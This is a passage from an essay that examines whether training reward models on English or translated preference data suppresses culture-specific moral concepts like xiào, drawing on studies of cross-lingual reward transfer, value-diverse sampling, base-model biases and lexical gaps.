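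Reward models produced these gains even when they were not very accurate. The Vietnamese model was hardly more accurate in its own language than always giving the most common verdict, and the dialogue models sometimes did worse than a rule based only on length. Human raters disagree a lot on these tasks, so some of this inaccuracy is expected. But a method that works with such a rough signal can succeed without capturing fine distinctions, including moral ones.

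### English as a lingua franca

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) went further in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, calling English preference data a lingua franca for reward models. They assembled 86,000 English comparisons and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench, the English original of M-RewardBench.

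According to their summary, the English reward models beat the target-language ones by 3–4% on average. Much of this advantage came from one of the benchmark's four categories, reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming. The table shows the English models' advantage in percentage points, with and without that category.

| Test language | Llama, all categories | Llama, without reasoning | Qwen, all categories | Qwen, without reasoning |
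| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 |

When reasoning tasks are excluded, the average advantage falls from about 4 points to about 1.5, and in Chinese it becomes a disadvantage. That disadvantage comes from ordinary chat, where the English models scored 14 and 11 points lower than the Chinese ones. The Llama version picked the better Chinese reply only 54.7% of the time, barely above chance. Requests for moral advice, such as how to care for an ailing parent, are more like chat than programming, so the chat results are more relevant here.

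English also seems to help with reasoning in other kinds of training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine models by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and much of the improvement in the training language carried over to others. Models rewarded for reasoning in English did better than models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the prompt, even in languages they had trained on. These findings may not extend to moral judgments, however, because a sum has the same answer in every language and a moral question may not.

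The safety category is the closest to morality, since it tests whether a reward model favours suitable responses to harmful requests. The English models did better in all eight safety comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But the test items were translated from an English benchmark and kept their English labels. The result shows that English standards of safety carry over to Korean text, and does not show whether Korean speakers share those standards.

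The whole comparison has a similar problem. The "Chinese" reward model learned from machine translations of the same English data, so no Chinese speakers had judged Chinese answers for its training data. Hong and colleagues therefore compared the English data with its translation. Their results are a good reason not to translate preference data when the original works well enough, but they can't show whether English judgements can replace native ones.

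To explain the transfer, they gave the reward models the same passages in five languages and measured how similar the internal representations had become. English training left these representations closest to those of the original multilingual model, while training on Korean translations made the representations of different languages most similar. So a reward model that learns only from English does not necessarily flatten distinctions between languages that its base model already makes. However, the passages came from a reading test, and differences between languages are not the same as differences between moral concepts.

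### Transfer in 2026

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), training a generative judge in one language improved its judgments in others, with gains mostly carrying over from languages with a lot of data to those with less. *CroCo* (2026) is the fullest recent test of a scalar reward model. It used an existing reward model, built on a multilingual base but trained only on English preferences, to tune two policies with 9 billion and 3 billion parameters.

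The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had each policy write 64 answers to every prompt. The reward model scored the answers. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer about two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one. They then trained each policy on these pairs with DPO.

The method works because only the gap between two scores matters. If the reward model scores every Danish answer 0.9 points too low, the error cancels out in any comparison between two Danish answers. So the scores don't have to mean the same thing in Danish and Dutch, as long as the order within each language is right. The average scores for the 9-billion-parameter policy differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of about 6 points within a language.

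On open-ended prompts in each of seven languages, a language-model judge preferred the tuned versions of both policies, with win rates from 53.8% to 58.4% for the larger policy and from 55.5% to 66.3% for the smaller one. Gains were smaller with a second judge, which rated the smaller policy slightly worse after tuning in Danish and English. The larger policy also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. On structured tests such as reading comprehension, its scores changed by between −1.3 and +3.6 points. Fine-tuning directly on translated answers did much worse, lowering scores by up to 11.3 points.

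The design may also appeal to anyone worried about missing moral concepts. *CroCo* translates only the prompts, whereas translated preference data contains translated answers too. The policy writes the candidate answers itself, using whatever it has learned from native text. If it had been trained on a lot of Mandarin moral writing, some of the 64 answers about the ailing parent might well be based on *xiào*, and the reward model could at least choose one of them.

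The reward model might still choose badly, because the cancellation only removes errors that affect a whole language. If the model underrates answers that use a particular moral concept, it will rank them too low against other answers in the same language. Nobody has checked whether this happens. *CroCo* did not directly measure the quality of the rankings in each language, had no human evaluation, and covered only European languages in Latin script.

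### When the alternative is nothing

The practical case for a common score is that preference data is scarce. Raw text exists in a great many languages, even if only as religious texts, but preference data requires people to read and judge answers. Developers should ideally collect it again from time to time, because policies learn to exploit an old reward model. Lin and colleagues note that large collections of preference data exist for only a handful of languages. Wu and colleagues could use only three languages from their multilingual dialogue dataset because most of the languages in it had too little data.

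For speakers of most languages, the realistic choice may be between a reward model from elsewhere and none at all. Without one, a chatbot will probably follow instructions less well and may handle dangerous requests badly. One reward model can also serve any number of languages, which costs far less than building one for each. I think this is a strong argument for using transfer today.

The view that one score can serve many languages is weaker when applied to a local moral concept. A chatbot that isn't trained on a reward model's scores keeps using the concept about as often as before. A chatbot trained on scores from a reward model built for another language may use it less, if those scores are slightly biased against it. So this training can make a chatbot better overall but worse at preserving the concept.

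There is also a middle course. Lin and colleagues start from the premise that each language has its own distribution of preferences, shaped by grammar and culture among other things. They don't look for one reward model that suits every language. They look for a starting point from which a reward model can quickly adapt to any of them, by minimising

E[L(φ − α∇L(φ; τ); τ)]

φ stands for the reward model's parameters, τ for a language, L for the Bradley–Terry loss on that language's data, and α for the size of a training step. The term inside the brackets is the loss after one training step on data from language τ. This loss is averaged over languages, so a good starting point is one that a little data from each language can improve a lot.

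With 100 comparisons in the target language, this approach and a version for DPO improved win rates by up to 33.4% over standard methods, and they still did better with more than 1,000. Each adapted reward model still gives one number per answer. If this holds for moral questions, developers with little local data would have a reason to start with a shared model, but little reason to avoid collecting local judgements.

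### General quality and moral concepts

The main objection to this evidence is that the tasks mostly test general quality. People almost everywhere would agree that a summary should contain the main point, or that code should run. One low-scoring answer in *CroCo* replied to a question about a drain plug by discussing autonomous vehicles, which people would reject whatever their moral vocabulary. Success on such tasks is weak evidence about questions where moral vocabularies lead people to different answers. Wu and colleagues also expect transfer to weaken on culture-specific tasks, though they consider it a mild assumption that a good answer in English is still good in Spanish.

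A defender of the common score can reply that what makes moral advice good is partly the same in every language. An answer that invokes *xiào* but misreads the user's situation deserves a low rank in any of them. People in different cultures also share many moral concerns, so an English reward model should get many moral comparisons right. That seems plausible to me, but it doesn't address the comparisons that depend on a local concept, which are the ones where erasure would occur.

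*CroCo*'s pairs illustrate this limit. The rejected answers are usually much worse than the preferred ones, so even a rough ranking can separate them. The reward model has to choose between a good answer based on *xiào* and a good answer based on autonomy at an earlier step, when it picks the best of the 64. None of these experiments tested that choice. To do so, researchers would need to ask people who hold the concept of *xiào* to rank several good answers, some of which use it, and compare their rankings with the reward model's.

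## The view that the loss comes from the data, not the score

If the data view is right, reward models should lose fewer moral concepts when developers improve the inputs to the score. Research has concentrated on two inputs: the candidate answers that people compare and the base model that developers turn into a reward model. When the candidates are poor, moral concepts are absent from the comparisons. A slanted base model can make the reward model misrank answers even when the right ones are among the candidates.

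### What people wanted and what models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked their favourite of four answers to each.

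Three of the four answers were designed to differ in values. For 70% of the prompts, they differed along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. Two of the three answers reflected opposite poles, and the third was balanced. The fourth answer was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

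A traditional or survival pick counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Most people's averages were near the middle in every country, but many people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same two dimensions. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, a uniformity the researchers call algorithmic monoculture. The models' scores matched only 41% of the human ones.

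The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The researchers left out cases where participants chose the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so the figure doesn't mean that people disliked most of what the models wrote. They excluded these cases because Llama's default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and would have given that side two of the four candidates. With the default picks included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational.

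On these prompts, people disagreed with others in their own country, and the two dimensions didn't explain differences between countries. Some of the missing answers, such as advice grounded in religious faith, are therefore ones that English speakers want too.

### Why nobody can learn from an answer that nobody sees

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of people wants a reply that draws on their faith, and another wants a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, both groups have to choose among those, and their choices can't show who wanted a reply that draws on faith.

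The same point follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. Write the score as a weighted sum of features, φ·ψ(x, y), as Lin and colleagues do. If the features stay fixed, one training step on one comparison changes the weight on feature k by

Δφ_k = α(1 − p)[ψ_k(x, y_w) − ψ_k(x, y_l)]

where α is the step size and p is the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the judge actually made. Let feature k measure how far an answer reasons from *xiào*. If neither answer does so at all, the bracket is zero and the weight doesn't move, whatever the judge thinks about filial duty. A million comparisons of this kind are no more informative about *xiào* than one. In a real network the features change during training as well, so the score of a *xiào* answer will drift, but the drift has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of *xiào*.

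The bracket is also close to zero when both answers express the same values. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in verbosity, tone or writing style, and only slightly in stance. This would explain why training on them barely changed the values models had learned in earlier fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues translated UltraFeedback into five languages, which is unlikely to have added a contrast in values that the English lacked.

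Developers usually show judges up to four answers at a time. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60–80% of cases, a set of four samples from a model contained no traditional answer or no survival answer. Averaged across models, 85% of sets had no traditional answer and 70% had no survival answer. If every sample had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a judge would need to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one. In practice it would take more, because some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional answer.

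Zhang and colleagues tested several temperatures and found that raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often, did not consistently produce a wider range of values. Using more models didn't solve the problem either. PRISM, a preference dataset with annotators from 75 countries, took its candidate responses from 21 models, but if those models all favor similar values, sampling from them is much like sampling repeatedly from one.

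### Asking for different answers

The remedy that worked was a short instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four answers together, so one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default, so a concept can be absent from the candidates even when the base model can express it.

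One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four default replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. When asked for diverse values, the model wrote one reply saying life isn't all about productivity and others that tried to get the user back to work.

The researchers then tested whether the new candidates changed what a model could learn. They took prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidates: default samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from one model. In every set, GPT-4o chose the answer that best expressed a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did, so 50% means no change. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter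 model after fine-tuning and DPO.

| Value to be learned | One model, default samples | 21 models, default samples | One model, deliberately different answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

The most direct evidence for the data view is that the deliberately different answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, across four training methods, two model sizes and four values. With DPO, models using the same kind of single score learned almost nothing about traditional values from one set of candidate answers and a great deal from another.

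The experiment was easier than the real task in one respect: each run had one judge with one consistent aim, so there was no disagreement among annotators for the score to reflect. None of the methods involved training a separate reward model.

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among three deliberately different answers and one default answer in the first turn of a conversation, and among four different ones in later turns. They were instructed to follow their own opinions. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. So the dataset keeps the disagreements between judges and some of the reasons for their choices,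 both of which the InstructGPT data lost.

English still had a large role in it. The task instructions were in English, annotators had to know some English, and they wrote their reasons in English. The 1,146 ready-made prompts were translations from English, though annotators also wrote their own prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the candidate answers.

### What the base model brings

Reward models also start with leanings of their own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and there are about 128,000 of them for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Two reward models from the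 same developer differed sharply. The one built on Gemma gave very high scores to several forms of "love", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the "best" thing, all ten reward models showed this tendency, but only two did once the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is. For the "worst" thing, eight showed it even after that adjustment. A moral term that seldom appears in English text may therefore start at a disadvantage. This is only a tendency, though, as the Gemma-based model put near the top "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

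Some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", scored near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the misranking comes from the data. The same could happen to *xiào* if most of the answers that mentioned it were rejected for guilt-tripping the user.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the difference between Llama and Gemma more carefully. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and two word lists validated by psychologists. The first list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). As answers to the questions about the best thing, agency words ranked higher in the six Llama-based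 reward models and communion words ranked higher in the four Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for the questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43).

These preferences are relative. On average, the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. In the Llama-based models they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words outnumbered agency words even there.

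The second list sorts words into five types of moral concern, following an older version of a psychological scheme called moral foundations. When the questions were positive, words for authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words for care, loyalty and purity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The negative questions should have reversed all five differences, but clearly reversed only the one for care. For loyalty, authority and purity, the same family ranked the words higher both times. A reward model that rates loyalty words relatively highly as answers to both "best" and "worst" may favour those words whatever the question. The results for care, agency and communion are therefore firmer evidence about values.

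To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. The same split between agency and communion appeared in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to the words, both after instruction tuning and after pretraining alone. The researchers also ran the formula for the ideal policy backwards, since the ratio of two models' probabilities reveals the reward that would turn one model into the other. They scored each word by

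½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever write from dominating the list. "Freedom" came out at the top. "Love" came out at the bottom, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

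### How much data it takes to move a base model

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on the two small base models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. With subsets of another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of the difference. As the two reward models moved closer together, the score for "choice" rose in the Gemma-based one and the score for "families" rose in the Llama-based one. Enough human judgements can therefore correct a base model's leanings.

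There is no reason to think that 100,000 comparisons are enough in general. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and after 100,000 comparisons it still differed widely from the other two. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though this may be because their developers used a training method that deliberately preserves some of what the base model has learned.

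Few languages have close to 100,000 comparisons. Even Community Alignment averages under 40,000 each for French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. A reward model trained on the comparisons in any one of these languages would probably keep much of its base model's slant, although nobody has tested this outside English. Only a small share of those comparisons would include answers that use a rare concept.

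It is debatable whether these results support the data view. A base model's values presumably come largely from its pretraining text, which is data in a broad sense. But a team that builds on someone else's base model can't change that text, and hiring different annotators will only partly compensate for its influence. The team can choose another base model, which Christian and colleagues argue is a choice of values as much as of performance.

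### When the data do contain the difference

If the data were the whole problem, data with clear differences in values should produce models with clear differences in values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. It starts from the answers that people in 20 countries gave to a nationally representative survey of values. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic questions with a preferred and a rejected reply, which produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English. From these comparisons, a simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% by chance.

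Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries, and compared the copies with national profiles from GLOBE, an independent study of culture in 62 societies. Each copy moved closer to its country's profile, and errors fell by 16% to 28%. People in India and Japan found the new answers more typical of their country's values than the original model's answers. The difference was not statistically significant in Brazil.

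But the five copies differed far less than the five countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone kept 30%. Every country had its own model, so the loss can't come from forcing several countries into a common score. Having a score can't explain all of the loss either, since fine-tuning doesn't use one and still lost most of the variation. One plausible cause is that all five copies started from the same Llama model and did not move far from it. Still, the gap between 18% and 30% suggests that preference training compresses differences further, even when the data contain them.

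Community Alignment did less well on the same test. Training on it brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, even though there were more comparisons from Brazil. This may be partly because Agarwal and colleagues measured distance from a national average, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that people mostly disagree within countries and built their dataset to record those disagreements.

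### Concepts outside the scheme

All of these studies measure values that researchers had listed in advance, which limits what they can show about concepts with no ready translation. GPT-4o classified answers as traditional using a definition that included "religion, parent-child ties, deference to authority". An answer based on *xiào* would fit this definition, but so would one telling the user that the Bible commands children to honour their parents. The share of sets with a traditional answer could therefore rise from 15% to 60% even if no answer reasoned from *xiào*.

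The survey answers were also written in English, by Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers selected and labelled them, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. The traditional answers that a participant read in Hindi were therefore translations of text generated by an American company's model. In some countries, the researchers dropped a few prompts that would not transfer culturally, such as one about scoring well on the SAT, the American college entrance test. That was sensible for a survey, but it removed cases where translation fails.

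Zhang and colleagues did look for values outside their scheme. In an earlier exploratory study, they asked about 200 people in each country to write the answers they would have liked. The two dimensions from the World Values Survey stood out in these answers. But each participant saw only 14 prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed relevant values.

Asking a model for deliberately different answers has a similar limit, because the model decides what counts as different. Asked for diverse values about procrastination, GPT-4o varied the balance between productivity and rest, a familiar theme in English-language self-help. A Mandarin speaker might want a reply about letting down people who are counting on them, but the instruction doesn't make such a reply likely. Developers might do better to generate candidates in the user's language. Zhang and colleagues found that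 some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English, and they suggest translating such answers back as another source of variety, though they haven't tried it yet.

The word lists are narrower still, since every word on them is English. They can show that one reward model scores "freedom" higher and another scores "love" higher, but many languages have words for both ideas. Christian and colleagues kept to English because reward models are trained mostly on English data. Their method could be extended to other languages, because the models' vocabularies already include words from them. When they compared Llama and Gemma, the Chinese characters for "love" (爱 and 愛) appeared at the same end of the list as the English word. A concept like *xiào* would be a harder test, because no English word list shows where it should rank, and only people who use the concept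 could supply that ranking.

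## Do moral concepts resist translation?

English has no single word for *xiào*, but people who call a concept untranslatable may mean any of three things:

1. The other language has no word for it.
2. The other language has no short phrase for it either.
3. Speakers of the other language can't grasp it, even after someone explains it.

Languages commonly lack words for concepts that other languages name, and this is often harmless. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, define a lexical gap as a concept that lacks a single-word equivalent in another language, even if several words can express it. One of their examples is the Japanese *komorebi*, sunlight filtering through trees. *Crowdsourcing lexical diversity* gives the Arabic *suhur*, the meal before each day's fast in Ramadan. A short phrase conveys the meaning in both cases,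 at least for readers who know what Ramadan is.

Sometimes every short phrase misleads, and a speaker needs a whole paragraph. That takes time and patience, but the concept still gets across.

The erasure view holds that the loss is inevitable, which is true only if explanation also fails, or nearly fails. If an English-speaking judge can understand *xiào* after reading a paragraph about it, then the judge can give an informed verdict on an answer that includes that paragraph. Whether models write such answers, and whether judges have the patience to read them, depends on choices that developers make. A milder version of the view could rest only on the lack of a short English equivalent. Concepts that need a paragraph might keep losing to concepts with short names because a paragraph is more work for everyone, though developers could choose to accept that extra work.

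### Four moral terms

The table gives a common English gloss for each of three moral terms. It also gives a near-synonym for a fourth term, which English speakers rarely think of as foreign to anyone.

| Term | Gloss | What the gloss keeps | What it drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Xiào* (Mandarin) | Filial piety | Children owe something to their parents | Support without reverence isn't enough, and a good child may object when a parent is wrong |
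| *Ubuntu* (Zulu and Xhosa) | Humanity | Kindness to others | People become fully human through their relationships |
| *Dharma* (Sanskrit) | Duty | Obligation | What people ought to do depends on their place in society and their stage of life |
| Fair (English) | Just | Impartial treatment | Even small everyday dealings have rules that bind everyone taking part |

In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think *xiào* just means feeding their parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too. The difference, he says, is reverence. Elsewhere he advises children to object gently when their parents are going wrong. Someone who knew only the phrase "filial duty" might tell the user with the ailing parent that paying for a good care home is enough, or that they must come home if the parent orders it. Both answers miss something important about *xiào* that the first three sentences of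 this paragraph explain in English.

People usually explain *ubuntu* with a Zulu proverb, that a person is a person through other people. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 left the word untranslated in its English text, which called for *ubuntu* but not for victimisation. Two years later the country's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, and several judges explained in English what the word meant and why it counted against executions. So the judges were able to use the concept in English by borrowing the word and explaining it in a few pages.

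*Dharma* is harder to translate. According to the *Bhagavad Gita*, it is better to follow one's own *dharma* badly than someone else's well. An English reader can learn this rule quickly, but to understand why anyone would live by it, they also need to know something about caste, rebirth and the order of the world, which a paragraph can only introduce. In Buddhist texts, the same word usually means the Buddha's teaching.

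The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that "fair" is a culturally specific concept. Other European languages have words for justice, but in her view none has an exact equivalent of "fair", and German has borrowed the English word. A child can say "that's not fair" about a board game without accusing anyone of injustice. If Wierzbicka is right, English isn't a neutral language for judging other cultures' moral concepts, and a rubric that tells judges to reward "fair" answers will change slightly in meaning when someone translates it.

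These explanations restore much of the word's descriptive content, but it is less clear that they would let an outsider apply it correctly to new cases, which John McDowell doubted. To test this directly, researchers could explain *xiào* to English speakers, ask them to judge unfamiliar family disputes, and compare their verdicts with those of people who grew up with the concept. The experiments below concern seasonings, emotions and everyday vocabulary, so they provide only indirect evidence about moral terms.

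### What a missing word costs

The best experiment on how lexical gaps hinder communication is by Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*. They found ten categories, such as "beverages", that have a name in English but no common equivalent in Chinese, and ten the other way round. One of the Chinese terms was *tiáowèipǐn*, which covers anything people use to season food, from pepper and sugar to soy sauce.

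A participant called the Director saw a grid of nine words, three of which belonged to one of the categories, and wrote a clue for those three. A Matcher who spoke the same language then tried to pick them out. Rissman and colleagues scored Matchers by the share of targets they picked minus the share of other words they picked. Accuracy was 74% when the language had no word for the category and works out to about 79% when it had one.

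The whole advantage came from clues that used the word itself. When Directors described the category in some other way, people whose language had a word for it did no better than people whose language lacked one. The word also had no measurable effect on how similar people found the things in a category. English speakers found mountains, valleys and rivers about as similar as Chinese speakers did, although only Chinese has a common word for all three.

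This suggests that a missing word makes a concept somewhat harder to communicate without making it harder to think about. But the categories were chosen to be familiar to both groups, which makes the task easier than explaining *dharma*. In other ways the task was harder than writing an answer, because English clues averaged 2.2 words and Matchers couldn't ask questions. Rissman and colleagues describe the limit as practical, not absolute, and suggest that a good translator might overcome it. They also warn that a small disadvantage could add up over many exchanges, which is roughly how erasure would happen on the milder view.

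These gaps seem to appear in language models' internal representations. Jung and colleagues recorded how several bilingual models represented Korean and English emotion adjectives in the sentence "I am X", then measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words without an equivalent were usually further from their nearest neighbour. A classifier that used these distances identified 18 of the 19 Korean words without an equivalent and 26 of the 27 English ones, though it also flagged some words that have equivalents.

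A reward model built on a good bilingual model needn't treat *xiào* as a synonym for "obedience", because the base model may already place the two some distance apart. But a word's lack of close neighbours doesn't show that the model has captured its meaning. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained mainly on English struggled to respond appropriately to people describing Korean emotions that English has no word for. Their method would be an easy way to search for gaps among moral words, which nobody has yet reported doing.

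Agreement between models is also a poor sign that a translation is adequate. In *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models*, Wan and Yu (2026) had four AI systems translate the *Four Books*, the core Confucian canon, into English and compared the results sentence by sentence. For each of 20 Confucian concepts, which did not include *xiào*, they averaged the similarity of the translations (1 means identical). The systems agreed most on sentences about kings (0.80) and virtue (*dé*, also 0.80), and less on those about ritual propriety (*lǐ*, 0.75) and the heart-mind (*xīn*, 0.74), which have no close English equivalents.

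The differences are small compared with the variation between sentences about the same concept. *Rén* scored 0.80, even though scholars have long argued about how to translate it. "Benevolence" is a common choice, and systems that have all learned this conventional translation will agree no matter what it leaves out. Wan and Yu caution that their figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

### Words that do have translations

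A word with a standard translation may still mean something different in the other language. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared dictionary equivalents for 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages. For each word, they found the 100 words that people use in the most similar contexts, translated those, and checked whether the translations were related in the same way in the other language. For example, the words closest to "beautiful" in English include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", but their French translations are much further from *beau*.

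The score is a correlation, so 1 would mean the two words relate to their neighbours in exactly the same way. A comparison of two different collections of English text only reached 0.53, so 0.53 is a more realistic ceiling. Words for numbers, time and close relatives scored 0.49 or higher, while "food" scored 0.42, "sad" 0.32 and "move" 0.14. Meanings matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for geography and the history of the languages.

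"Son" and "daughter" therefore translate better than most words, but translating them doesn't establish what sons and daughters owe their parents. The results also suggest a less sharp line between translatable and untranslatable words. If "sad" only partly matches its translations, then *xiào* may be an extreme case of a common mismatch, and even data translated entirely with standard equivalents can change in meaning.

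Moral words are mostly abstract, so it would be useful to know whether abstract words vary more in meaning across languages than concrete ones. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that they do, but Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between abstractness and variation.

How similar languages seem also depends on the method. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared 53 languages on 13 dimensions that brain research suggests are basic, such as colour, touch, emotion and social life. The average similarity between languages on these dimensions was 0.63 (a transformed correlation). It fell to 0.33 when they compared words by their nearest neighbours, as Thompson and colleagues had. Languages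 may share a broad structure of meaning but differ in the details, which probably include local moral concepts. However, Fu and colleagues didn't include morality as a dimension.

Emotion words show a similar split, and are closer to moral vocabulary because many moral judgements involve anger, shame or pity. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, looked for cases in 2,474 languages where one word names two emotions. Persian, for example, uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret. They grouped 24 emotions by how often the emotions share a word, and compared the groupings between 20 language families. Agreement between families averaged only 0.09 for emotions, against 0.35 for colours, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anger was linked to envy in one family and to hatred and pride in another. Some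 Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

Nearly all the language families nonetheless separated emotions mainly by how pleasant and how physically arousing they are. Pleasantness was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families that Jackson and colleagues could test. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that common structure will protect local concepts, because languages agree best on whether a feeling is good or bad. That is a thin distinction, much like the one annotators make when they pick the better answer, and a single score would keep it anyway.

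### Evidence of common ground

Some basic moral ideas turn up everywhere researchers have looked. A team led by Gerard Saucier found words for "good", "bad", "disobedient" and "ashamed" in all 12 of the very different languages it examined, according to a Harvard Business Review item reposted as *hbr daily stat morality and competence* (2014).

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry and co-authors tested the prediction that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements of these behaviours. The judgement was favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a show of dominance.

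*Xiào* includes helping relatives and deferring to superiors, so English speakers already approve of much of it. In a sense, *xiào* has more support here than the rival answer, because personal autonomy isn't among the seven.

But societies can agree that something is good and disagree about how much it matters. Suppose one answer advises someone to go home and help a parent, and another advises them to stay and keep a promise to colleagues who have helped them. A judge could score each answer by adding up weights, w₁ for helping relatives and w₂ for keeping faith with people who have helped you. The evidence from 60 societies suggests that both weights are positive everywhere, but the first answer wins if w₁ > w₂ and the second wins if w₂ > w₁. Communities that value the same behaviours can therefore want opposite rankings from a reward model. Curry and his co-authors also looked only for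 the seven behaviours they had predicted, so their method couldn't have found an eighth that some society considers central.

Although Wierzbicka thinks "fair" is very hard to translate, she and her colleague Cliff Goddard propose about 65 basic meanings that every language can express, including "someone", "do", "want", "good", "bad", "because" and "if". They explain complicated words in short sentences built mostly from these meanings. A rough explanation of part of *xiào* might be: "My mother and father did many good things for me. Because of this, I want to do good things for them. If I don't do this, it is bad." This captures the gratitude but leaves out reverence and remonstrance, which would take more lines.

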